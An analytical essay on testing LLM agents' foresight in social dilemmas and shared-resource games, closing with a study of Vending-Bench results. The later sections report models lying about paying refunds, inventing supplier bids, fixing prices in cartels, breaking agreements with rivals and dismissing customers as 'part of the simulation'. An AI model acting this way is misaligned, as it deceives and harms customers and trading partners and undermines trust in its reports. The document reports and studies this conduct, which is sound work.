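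Finally, the test can make punishing another agent lower the punisher's own reward. An agent that counts only its present reward will then never punish, and a far-sighted selfish agent will do so only if it expects the target to treat it better afterwards. If punishing doesn't lower the punisher's reward, an agent needs no foresight to do it.

### Judging an action without its context

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, call rules like image scoring first-order because they depend only on the agent's own action. Second-order rules also depend on the partner's reputation, and third-order rules add the agent's own reputation and the wider social context.

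| What the agent did | First-order rule | Second-order rule that accepts justified retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with a good partner | good | good |
| Defected against a good partner | bad | bad |
| Defected against a bad partner | bad | good |
| Cooperated with a bad partner | good | good or bad, depending on the norm |

The third row matters most. Suppose everybody can see reputations, cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones. Agent A cheats once and gets a bad reputation. Its next partner, B, defects in response, while A cooperates because B is in good standing. Under the first-order rule, A is now good again and B is bad. B's next partner, C, then defects against B and becomes bad in turn. One agent is always in bad standing from then on, and each one after A is there only because it defected against a bad partner, as it was supposed to. Under the second-order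 rule, B keeps its good reputation and A regains its own by cooperating, so everyone is in good standing again after one round.

Under the first-order rule, retaliating damages an agent's own reputation, so a far-sighted selfish agent would cooperate even with cheats. A tester shouldn't mistake this for weakness or poor memory. A count of defections doesn't separate cheats from the agents that punish them, so the log should record whom the agent defected against and what it knew about that partner at the time.

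### Changing how long the game is likely to last

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Six of them began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and two copies each of a Google and an OpenAI model. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and strategies with higher average scores became more numerous in the next phase. Players scored 3 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. The prompt included an instruction to maximise total score, the payoffs, the history of the match and the probability that the match would end after each round.

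With these payoffs, cooperating with a grim trigger player earns more than defecting if the chance of another round is above (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. The table compares the expected earnings with how often the more advanced pair of models cooperated against all opponents. The expected earnings do not account for the 30-round cap, which few matches reached.

| Chance that each round is the last | Earned by always cooperating with grim trigger | Earned by always defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
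|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

At 75 per cent, Gemini grew from 2 to 16 of the 24 players, while GPT-4o-mini died out by the third phase.

An agent that cooperates for the sake of future rounds should stop when hardly any are left, but GPT-4o-mini cooperated even more. A tester who ran only the 10 per cent condition would have missed this and rated the two models about equally, and might have credited both with foresight. GPT-4o-mini did respond to the past, cooperating only 16 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent tournament just after a partner had exploited it. Its cooperation may have come from a trained habit of being agreeable or from giving weight to the partner's payoff, and the tournament results aren't enough to determine which. Neither explanation requires looking ahead, though the model may still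 be able to do so.

The models' written reasons are consistent with this. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify a sample of them. In the 75 per cent tournament, Gemini mentioned how long the match might last in 146 of its 148 sampled reasons, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 3 of 10. In one of its reasons, GPT-4o-mini cited the 75 per cent chance of the game ending but still concluded that it should cooperate, because this could build trust if the game went on.

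Gemini's near-total defection at a 75 per cent chance of ending is not a sign of myopia, because a far-sighted selfish agent would do the same. Its behaviour at 25 per cent is less clear. Cooperating with a reciprocating partner was still the better long-term choice, but Gemini cooperated in only 63 per cent of the sampled decisions in which it mentioned the horizon, against 82 per cent of the others. In one case, it gave the 25 per cent chance of an ending as a reason to put short-term points first. Gemini may be following a general rule that shorter games favour defection without calculating the threshold. However, each condition ran only once, and the mix of opponents shifted during the 10 per cent tournament but not during the 25 per cent one, so the drop from 85 to 77 per cent is weak evidence by itself.

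Merely mentioning future rounds can also raise cooperation. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models play prisoner's dilemmas with either a random ending or a fixed number of rounds. The models cooperated 33 per cent of the time when told that the game would continue with probability 0, but 16 per cent of the time when told that there would be one round, although the two games are the same. Claude 3.5 cooperated every time under the first wording and 37.5 per cent of the time under the second.

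Raising the continuation probability from 0.5 to 0.75 made almost no difference to the models' average cooperation rate, which was 38 per cent in both cases. With this game's payoffs, the threshold for cooperating against grim trigger is 0.54, so a far-sighted selfish agent facing a reciprocating partner should have started cooperating between those two values. In the human experiment that Zheng and his co-authors copied, cooperation rose from 27 to 38 per cent. The models also differed widely from one another, and o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated in any condition. A tester can detect the effect of wording with little extra work by including a version with a continuation probability of 0.

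### Reasoning models and shared projects

Several studies from 2025 found that models trained to reason step by step contribute less to public goods. This could mean that reasoning makes them short-sighted, but the studies' designs don't rule out other explanations.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use a game in which seven agents each receive 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds. Agents first choose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decide how many tokens to contribute. The game multiplies contributions by 1.6 and splits the result equally within each group. In the group with sanctions, a member can spend one token to give another member one token or to take three away. The prompts describe the rules but don't give the agents a goal.

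| Model | Average contribution, of 20 | Contributed 15 or more | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 66% | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 44% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 24% | 69% |

The share of large contributions was 44 per cent for o1-preview and 92 per cent for Llama, but other pairs of models don't show the same gap. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, made large contributions only 53 per cent of the time, less often than o3-mini at its high setting. Still, all four non-reasoning models contributed more on average than any of the five reasoning configurations. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high setting come from single runs.

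The sanctions are strong enough to make contributing worthwhile. If all seven agents are in one group, a member who contributes 20 tokens gets back only 4.6, so a member gains 15.4 by keeping them. But a member who keeps them loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token on punishment. A punisher recovers its token if the target contributes at least 4.4 more tokens in later rounds, because each contributed token returns 0.23 to every member. The other members benefit just as much without punishing, so a far-sighted selfish agent would prefer to leave the punishing to others.

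All the models rewarded more often than they punished, making at most 0.88 punishments per reward, while people in the original experiment made 1.66. Rewards are a weak incentive here, since it would take 16 reward tokens to offset the 15.4 a member gains by keeping its contribution. GPT-4o almost never punished, yet it always contributed more than 5 tokens. Punishment could also leave agents worse off. With o3-mini at its high setting, they earned an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

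Contributions in this game are a poor measure of foresight. Sanctions follow within the same round, so an agent that expects them has a reason to contribute even if it cares only about the present round. If it doesn't expect them, it has little to fear later, because nobody can identify it. The choice of group is more informative, since a group with sanctions could sustain contributions over many rounds. Agents using o1-mini chose the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time, against almost 100 per cent for Llama, and earned less. But the agents had no stated goal, so even this result is hard to interpret.

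*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, because one of its experiments changed only how much a single model reasoned. Four players each had 100 points and could put them into a pool that doubled them and split the total equally. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 per cent when it first had to write out 15 steps of reasoning. The reasoning version also contributed less in each of the five model families compared. The rate fell from 96 per cent with GPT-4o to 20 per cent with o1, but only from 99 to 93 per cent when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used extended thinking.

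Li and Shirado also let the models give up their own points to punish other players. After seeing one player take points from another, GPT-4o punished the taker in 98 per cent of trials and o1 did so in 59 per cent. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished slightly more often than the non-reasoning versions in this situation, but less often when they were the victims. Reasoning therefore had no general effect on punishment.

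The models didn't know whether they would play once or repeatedly. A model that defected may have failed to consider later rounds, or it may have assumed there was only one round and chosen correctly. The researchers therefore ran ten-round games as well. Each contribution added 100 points to the group's total, so four players could gain at most 4,000. Groups of four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 on average, and groups of four o1 agents gained 740. In mixed groups, GPT-4o agents contributed at first, but their contributions fell faster the more o1 agents there were. Groups with two of each model began with 57.5 per cent cooperation and ended below 50 per cent.

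The o1 agents tended to earn more than their GPT-4o partners in the same group, but that doesn't show whether free-riding was in their interest. A contributor puts in 100 points and gets 50 back, so it loses 50, and it receives 50 from each of the other agents' contributions. Free-riding once therefore leaves an agent worse off only if it causes the others to withhold more than one contribution later. To find out whether it does, a tester would have to run the same group twice, once with the agent free-riding and once with it contributing, and compare that agent's totals.

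*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* (ICLR 2026) delays the return by having groups contribute to a project that yields nothing until they reach a threshold. Qwen2.5-7B, which the study treats as the stronger reasoner, tended to free-ride, and its groups stalled. Llama3-8B groups reached the profitable stage. Messages that promised specific amounts raised contributions substantially, while vague appeals helped little. Outside incentives could fail while resources were scarce, and mixed populations were more likely to pass the threshold.

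This design tests foresight more directly, because a myopic agent has no reason to contribute to the project. But a far-sighted selfish agent may also refuse, if it expects the others to finish without it. A one-player version would distinguish the two, because the agent would have nobody else to leave the work to. Suppose the agent gives up 1 unit of reward in each of three rounds and then receives 1 in every later round. Contributing is worthwhile if γ³ is greater than 1/2, or γ is above about 0.79. We also can't conclude from the comparison between Qwen and Llama that reasoning caused the difference, because two small models from different developers differ in many other ways.

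### Which mechanisms restore cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of making selfish agents cooperate. They used four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma.
- A public goods game for three players.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other, at the same time, whether to share the returns.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name an amount from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named it also gets $2 from the other. Each player therefore wants to go just below the other, which drives both down to $2.

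Six model configurations played these games in every combination, with instructions to maximise their own points. They were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

In single encounters, the five newer configurations nearly always defected, including the two that didn't reason. The gap between reasoning and other models in the 2025 studies therefore doesn't appear in this test. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game. Defecting in these games doesn't show myopia, because it is the better choice in a single prisoner's dilemma or public goods game however far ahead an agent looks, and careful reasoning about what the other player will do also leads to defection in the other two games.

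The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. In the repetition condition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round. In the two reputation conditions, players change partners every round and see the records described earlier. A mediator is a published plan that acts for any player who delegates to it, for example by cooperating if everyone delegates and defecting otherwise. A contract sets payments between players that depend on their actions. Defecting against a cooperator gains 1 in this prisoner's dilemma, so a contract that makes the defector pay the other player 2 leaves defectors worse off than if they had cooperated. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

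In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Condition | Average payoff, all models equally common | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Single encounter | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
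| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mediators and contracts worked best, and they are useful controls because their consequences arrive in the same round. An agent that cooperates under a contract but defects against a repeated partner has at least understood the payoffs, so the tester can focus on how it handles later rounds. The averages also include weak players such as GPT-4o, which scored 0.24 with a mediator, while both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85. Selecting for payoff then made cooperation almost universal in repeated games, which suggests that the models that cooperated with repeated partners were serving their own interests.

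Reputation did much worse, although Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players can sustain cooperation in the version with fuller records if the game is likely enough to continue. The proof requires partners to treat a good record better than a bad one, and the models often didn't. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the last round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. A good reputation brings little benefit in such a population, so a far-sighted selfish agent could reasonably decide not to give up immediate gains to build one. A tester should therefore measure how much extra cooperation a good record brings before calling defection a mistake.

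Adding the earlier partners' records slightly reduced cooperation. In theory, an agent needs this information to tell justified retaliation from cheating, but the models seem to have used it poorly. In the reputation conditions, cooperation was also higher when records were shorter and when another round was less likely. Foresight would instead produce more cooperation when another round was more likely.

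In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models' cooperation barely changed when the continuation probability was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. A far-sighted agent would cooperate with a reciprocating partner at all three values, because the threshold for sustaining cooperation against grim trigger in this game is 0.5. The result therefore doesn't show that the models ignored the future. A fourth condition at 0.3, below the threshold, would have been more informative.

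### When nobody who matters sees the defection

Reputation can deter an agent only if its later partners learn what it did. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) varies how far this information spreads among small learning agents. Each agent forms an opinion of the agents it observes and can average that opinion with those of nearby agents or the whole population.

In the first game, 15 agents split into random tables of five for each round, and each plays one action against everyone at its table. An agent's opinion of a tablemate rises if the tablemate cooperates, and falls if the tablemate defects while the agent itself cooperates. The agents learned to defect without reputations, but with reputations they cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds, whether opinions spread a short distance, a longer distance or to everyone.

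Wu and Silva suggest that gossip made little difference because agents soon meet most of the population anyway, and a calculation supports this. In each round, a particular agent has a 4 in 14 chance of sharing a defector's table. The chance that it has done so at least once is 81 per cent after five rounds and 97 per cent after ten. In a population of 1,000 with tables of the same size, the chance would be only 4 per cent after ten rounds, and almost everyone would have to rely on gossip. A small test population can therefore make a reputation system look more effective than it would be in a large one.

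The experiment also adds each agent's reputation, a number from −1 to 1, directly to its reward. Among cooperators, a steady cooperator earns 2 from the game and gains 1 from its reputation, while a steady defector earns 3 and loses 1, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 2. Cooperating would yield more even if no partner changed its behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the agents learned to anticipate how partners would respond. Zhao and colleagues also let reputation alter the reward. An agent's reward depends more on its neighbours' payoffs, and less on its own, when the reputations around it are better. Their agents came to cooperate only when they learned slowly and had a high discount factor. In a test of social foresight, reputation should affect the agent only through what its partners do.

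Wu and Silva's second game is a version of the apple-collecting game of Perolat and colleagues, with ten agents that see only their surroundings. An agent's opinion of another falls when it sees the other take one of the last two apples in view, and rises when it sees the other leave such an apple alone. Without these reputations, the agents stripped the patches of apples, and their average return fell from a peak of about 67 to about 50. With reputations, it rose above 110, even when the agents didn't share their opinions. But when opinions were private, how long the apples lasted varied a lot between training runs. Sharing opinions made the apples last longer and the results more consistent.

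An agent that empties a patch out of sight keeps its reputation. If only one of the nine other agents sees it happen, the average opinion of the agent moves a ninth as far as if all nine had seen it. Sharing opinions with the whole group doesn't change this average, but it tells absent agents whom to avoid or punish. Agents can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival, and when everyone shared opinions, they aimed it more accurately at those with bad reputations.

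Sharing with everyone gave the highest returns but also the most unequal ones, perhaps because the whole group kept removing the same offenders before they could recover their standing. Sharing only with nearby agents preserved most of the benefit without the inequality. The rules can also lower the reputation of innocent agents. If an observer sees no apples around it, it lowers its rating of every agent in view, including one that arrived after the others had stripped the patch.

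In the first game, when everyone at a table defects, nobody judges anybody, so their reputation scores don't change. A tester who looked only at those scores could fail to notice that a group always defects.

The same problem can make a far-sighted agent look myopic. Suppose an agent cheats a partner that it will never meet again and that can't tell anyone. No later partner responds, so defecting is the best choice for a selfish agent at any γ. For each defection, the tester should therefore record how many of the agent's later partners knew about it before choosing their actions. If hardly any did, the test can't measure the agent's foresight until more partners learn about defections. The information they receive also has to be reliable. Wu and Silva assume that agents report their opinions truthfully, but a rival could ruin an honest agent's reputation with false reports, and that agent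 would then have less to lose by defecting.

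## Finding out why an agent ignored a consequence

When an agent drains a stock or cheats a partner, the log shows what it did in each round but usually not why. At least five explanations can fit the same log:

- The agent gives later reward little weight.
- It pursues only its own reward, and most of the harm falls on others.
- It can't predict the dynamics, for example how fast the stock regrows.
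- It correctly sees that the test contains no such consequence.
- It believes that nothing real is at stake.

These causes need different fixes. Retraining with longer episodes may help an agent that neglects later reward, but it won't help one that gets the arithmetic wrong. If the simulator never penalizes cheating, the test should be fixed, and the agent may not need any changes.

### Five explanations and their controls

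Each explanation predicts that one particular change to the test will alter the agent's behaviour. The last column lists something else that could produce the same result.

| Explanation | Control | Expected result if the explanation is right | Another possible cause of that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test contains no such consequence | Add it, for example as a reputation that later partners can see and act on | The agent behaves better once partners can respond | A visible score may prompt good behaviour even if nobody acts on it |
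| The agent can't predict the dynamics | Supply the regrowth forecast | The stock survives more often | The forecast may hint at what the tester wants |
| It pursues only its own reward | One user instead of several | The agent preserves the stock alone and overuses it in company | It may expect the other users to take everything |
| It gives later reward little weight | A longer horizon | More remaining rounds make no difference, even when they make restraint worthwhile | It may expect the run to end early |
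| It believes that nothing real is at stake | A changed instruction about who is affected | The agent behaves better when it thinks that people bear the loss | It may read the instruction as a request to be kind |

The order of the controls matters, because the later ones are hard to interpret if an earlier problem remains:

1. Check that the consequence exists. Run two scripted agents from the same random seed, one of which takes the suspect action once, and compare their later rewards. If these don't differ, a selfish agent was right to ignore the consequence.
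2. Supply the forecast. Before each decision, tell the agent how much stock each possible harvest would leave for the next round, without recommending a harvest.
3. Remove the other users, but keep the forecast. If the agent still drains the stock, neither ignorance of the regrowth rate nor indifference to others is a good explanation.
4. Stay with one user and vary how many rounds remain, or how long the loss takes to arrive.
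5. Change what the instruction says about the stakes, and leave the rules and payoffs alone.

Varying the delay can also give a rough estimate of how heavily the agent discounts later reward. Suppose an action gains the agent 10 now but loses it 15 after d rounds. An agent with discount factor γ should refrain if 15γᵈ is greater than 10. With γ at 0.9, it refrains when the loss is up to 3 rounds away, and with γ at 0.99, when it is up to 40 rounds away. If the agent refrains at a delay of 3 rounds but not at 4, it behaves like one with γ between 0.87 and 0.90. As in the energy study, an agent that expects the run to end soon could behave the same way, so the tester should state the continuation probability.

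Changing the instruction is the least reliable control, because the tester can't make a model believe the instruction. One solution is to test the opposite claim as well, by telling the agent plainly that everything is simulated. If it then behaves worse, its beliefs about the stakes matter. If nothing changes, it may have assumed a simulation all along. Some tendencies also barely respond to wording. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), models facing a social dilemma divided into a selfish type and an altruistic type, and this division held under every variation of the prompt.

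Most of these controls need a dummy version for comparison. For a visible reputation, the dummy is a score that everyone can see but no partner acts on. An agent that cooperates just as much when the score is a dummy is responding to being scored, so the test doesn't show whether it has foresight.

### A worked comparison

In an invented example, an agent shares a stock with three scripted users who always show restraint. The stock survives to the last round in 10 of 30 runs without a forecast and in 24 of 30 runs with one. The survival rates are 0.333 and 0.8, a difference of 0.467.

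To see how much of this could be chance, the tester calculates the standard error of the difference:

SE = √(0.333 × 0.667/30 + 0.8 × 0.2/30) = 0.113

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 0.467 ± 0.221, so the forecast raised survival by somewhere between about 25 and 69 percentage points in this test. Chance is a poor explanation for the increase, provided that the runs were independent. They would not be independent if all 30 used the same seed and the model's output had no randomness, because every run would then be identical.

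The agent may have been unable to predict regrowth, or it may have been able to but not tried until the forecast drew its attention to the next round. A dummy forecast of the same length about something irrelevant, such as the weather, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the stock survives in 12 of 30 runs with the dummy, the survival rate with the real forecast is still higher by 0.40, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.63, so the content of the forecast matters.

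The comparison also doesn't explain the 6 runs that failed despite the forecast. To test whether indifference to the other users caused those failures, the tester could repeat the forecast condition with a single user. If the stock then survived in 27 of 30 runs, the survival rate would rise by only 0.10, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.28, which is too uncertain to conclude that indifference was the cause.

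Small samples are a common problem in this field, and many tests use five runs per condition. If the agent survives 2 of 5 runs without the forecast and 4 of 5 with it, the same formula gives an interval from −0.15 to 0.95, and the formula is unreliable with so few runs. Ruling out an effect takes even more data. If the agent survives about a third of runs under both conditions, the tester needs roughly 170 runs of each to narrow the interval to 10 percentage points either side.

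### Knowing the rule and acting on it

Language models can fail to act on a rule they understand. The subskill tests in the original GovSim study suggested that many models overfished because they couldn't calculate a sustainable catch. Borah gave six models similar tests, with 50 questions each, for the version of SovSim in which a "king" chooses last. All six were nearly perfect at calculating the next round's pool. They also scored 92 to 96 per cent when asked to choose between taking the maximum at once and following a sustainable plan that earned more over several rounds.

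GPT-4o-mini scored 100 per cent on choosing a sustainable harvest. But when Borah put copies of it in the game, the copy playing the king took 96 per cent of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed in the first round of every run.

The king also loses reward by taking everything, so selfishness alone doesn't explain this. Suppose the pool is at 120 and the three other users take 15 each, which leaves 75. A king that takes everything earns a third of 75, or 25, and the game ends. A king that takes 15 earns 5 plus a quarter of the remaining 60, or 20 in total, and the pool grows back to 120. If the others continue to take 15, a king that waits until the last round to take everything can earn 20 in each of the first 11 rounds and 25 in the last, for a total of 245. Even a king that planned only one round ahead would do better to wait if its γ was above 0.2.

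Borah concludes that the king's behaviour, rather than faulty reasoning, causes the collapses. The tests partly support this, but answering a question that sets out both plans is easier than playing the game, where the model has to compare them unprompted. A tester could add the same comparison to the king's instructions. If the king then held back, the original problem would have been that it didn't apply its knowledge. If it still took everything, it could be giving little weight to later reward or treating the game as unimportant.

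Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, tried to use prompts to change how much weight models give to the future. Borah cites this work as evidence that such prompting makes the use of a shared resource more sustainable. The prompts drew on a psychological questionnaire with 12 statements about how much a person considers later outcomes. One group of agents received the five long-term statements, such as being willing to give up immediate happiness for future outcomes. Another received the seven short-term statements, such as acting only on immediate concerns, and a third received neither set. All three groups were told to earn as much reward as possible.

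In the main game, two agents collected apples from two regions that held at most five apples each. At each step, the chance of a new apple in a region equalled the number of apples there divided by five, so it was 80 per cent with four apples left and 20 per cent with one. The game ended early if both regions were empty. Agents with the long-term statements waited or moved to the other region when apples ran low. They made the apples last longer and earned more than the agents with no statements. This held for both models tested, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The default agents were short-sighted, but agents with the short-term statements were even greedier.

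The long-term statements improved the agents' play without including a forecast or a recommended harvest, so the agents must already have understood the game well enough to do better. This is evidence against inability to predict as the main explanation for these two models. The improvement doesn't establish that the models give later reward little weight by default, because the statements also included praise for sacrifice and advice to take warnings seriously. An agent could follow that advice without comparing present and future rewards.

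Another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that something like this happened. They changed the model's internal activity while it was choosing, rather than the prompt. They recorded the activity under long-term and short-term statements, found the direction in which it mainly varied, and added that direction back with an adjustable strength. Greater strength made the apples last longer. But beyond a certain point the agents earned no more, because they left apples on the ground that they could safely have taken. A planner that weighed future rewards correctly would have picked them. The intervention seems to have made the agents more restrained in general, which only sometimes amounted to good planning.

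Causes can also hide each other. Nguyen and colleagues gave all of these agents some practical advice as well, meant to help them remember events, avoid invalid actions and avoid doing irreversible damage through poor coordination. They then measured what the advice added:

| Agent's prompt | Change in group reward from the advice, Llama 3.1 | Change in group reward from the advice, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
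| No statements about the future | +8.0 | −1.0 |
| Short-term statements | +4.25 | −0.25 |
| Long-term statements | +30.75 | +43.75 |

Advice alone didn't help Qwen, so a tester who tried only that would have ruled out practical difficulties as an explanation too early. The advice helped a lot once the agent was also told to consider the future. When two explanations are plausible, testing four conditions is therefore safer: neither control, each one alone, and both together.

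Wording also matters. In five-player games modelled on GovSim, Nguyen and colleagues compared the direction derived from the full questionnaire with one derived from a plain statement of preferring long-term or short-term benefits. The resource lasted 7 rounds in the fishing game, 9 in the pasture game and 10 in the pollution game with the questionnaire version, but only 4, 2 and 2 with the plain version. If one instruction to think ahead fails, the tester should try another before concluding that the agent can't plan ahead.

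### Unpaid refunds in Vending-Bench

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, developed Vending-Bench, a simulated business run by a language model. In the current version, the model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. Only its final bank balance counts towards its score, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the published score is an average of five runs, and that this version added difficulties such as dishonest suppliers.

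Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an average balance of just over $8,000. In its review of the year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars, according to the website Claude World, which summarised Andon Labs' findings. Andon Labs later reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all lied about paying refunds.

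In a real business, customers who don't get their money back may stop buying. Whether Opus 4.6 ignored such a loss depends on whether the simulator contains it. The best available evidence is the description of the original simulator by Andon Labs' founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*. Each day, the program calculates the sales of each product as follows:

1. It starts from a base level of sales and adjusts it for the difference between the machine's price and a reference price.
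2. It multiplies the result by factors for the day of the week, the month and the weather.
3. It rewards a good variety of products and penalises too many options, by up to 50 per cent.
4. It adds random noise, rounds the number, and limits it to the stock in the machine.

None of these steps depends on how the agent has treated its customers. Under this rule, an unpaid refund would save money without reducing later sales, so an agent maximizing only its balance would be right to refuse every refund. But the description covers the original version and doesn't mention refunds. These sources don't establish whether the current version uses the same rule, so we can't tell from them whether unpaid refunds reduce later sales.

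The model's instructions support a different explanation. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports that the model was told to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". An agent that follows this literally will count a customer's loss only if it affects the balance. The paper also reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. Its refusals are therefore compatible with at least three of the five explanations: that there was no later loss to consider, that it was pursuing only its own reward, and that it thought the customers weren't real.

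An agent can also fail to pay a refund because it has forgotten the complaint. Opus 4.8 did better at a "High" reasoning setting than at "Max". Andon Labs hypothesizes that the extra reasoning filled the model's context, the text it can consider at once, so the system had to compress earlier events more than twice as often. A model could lose track of a complaint this way. A simple control would be to give the model a daily list of open complaints. If refunds went up, forgetting would be a likely cause of the missed payments.

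One run of the original benchmark shows a clearer case of misunderstanding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock its machine with products that hadn't arrived yet. It also misread the failure condition as ten days without sales, when it was actually ten days in a row of failing to pay a $2 daily fee. The model then "closed" the business and, when the fee continued, tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's context filled up. A tester who saw only the final balance might have concluded that the model was short-sighted.

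### Cartels and broken agreements

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines and can email each other. Opus 4.6 recruited its rivals into a cartel and, according to Inc., proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

Price-fixing is poor evidence of myopia. A cartel is worth joining only if it keeps prices up in later periods, so an agent that wants to join one must give at least some weight to future income. Sellers who keep to the agreed price are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. This behaviour fits an agent that looks ahead but cares only about its own income.

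Opus 4.8 showed the same mixture. In one run it agreed to fix prices and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It often threatened rivals with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed prices, which makes little sense unless it expected them to respond. Andon Labs found less price-fixing than in earlier Claude models and none of their other deception. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it seemed to do so out of fear of the consequences. In one case it considered whether another agent might report it, and decided to go ahead because the rules didn't forbid coordination.

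Claude Fable 5 was a partial step back, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It lied to a supplier about a competing quote, and in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 it was the only model to propose fixing prices. In separate business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. The formula from the worked comparison gives a difference of 0.42, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.78. An exact test is more reliable with samples this small, and it gives about a 10 per cent probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but Andon Labs found that this didn't fully account for its collusion.

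Fable 5's written reasoning contains the most direct evidence that a model thought nothing real was at stake. The model considered skipping a payment, apparently to a customer, because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". But in one run it first called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later considered proposing it with "plausible deniability", so the same log supports two incompatible accounts of what the model cared about. Andon Labs reads such remarks as rationalisations. If that is right, the belief may have only excused a decision the model would have made anyway, and only changing the instructions could show whether the belief had any effect.

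A model that suspects it is in a simulation doesn't always behave worse. Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about what punishments the simulation might contain, and it turned down one offer to collude because colluding was "probably against the rules".

Some press reports confuse two different tests of Claude Opus 5. In the single-player test, it came first with a mean balance of $11,182 over five runs. In the Arena round of 24 July 2026, it came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* links the $11,182 to "competitive" operation, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives it as the winning balance in the contest. This mistake suggests that Opus 5 earned its record by mistreating rivals,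 but the single-player test has no rival machines.

TechRepublic also reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents, and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The best-documented broken agreement involves GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

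Whether this was short-sighted depends on how the rivals respond. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so suppose three sellers with the same price share the customers equally and a cheaper seller gets them all. For every three customers, Sol would earn $0.65 by keeping the agreement and $1.92 by undercutting it. If the rivals retaliated by permanently cutting their prices to cost, Sol would earn nothing afterwards, and undercutting would be a mistake for any γ above 0.66 per price change. If they only matched the new price, Sol would lose one cent in each later period, and the losses would take 127 periods to cancel out the gain. Sol finished first in that round, but the result doesn't show whether breaking the agreement helped.

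GPT-5.5, by contrast, never accepted an invitation to fix prices in the five runs with Fable 5, and it finished ahead of Fable 5. It had also beaten Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) describes GPT-5.5's tactics there as clean, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. That account relies on a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, although he was citing Andon Labs' results. GPT-5.5's success shows that a model can win without lying or joining a cartel, but not that honesty increased its balance, because the models also differ in how well they negotiate, set prices and keep the machine stocked.

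### A version of the test that could settle it

Andon Labs could learn much more about how the agent handles refunds by adding a rule that each unpaid refund of $3 permanently lowers sales by 1 per cent, and telling the agent about it. If the machine makes a profit of $100 a week, refusing a refund saves $3 but loses $1 in every remaining week, so paying leaves a higher balance whenever more than three weeks remain.

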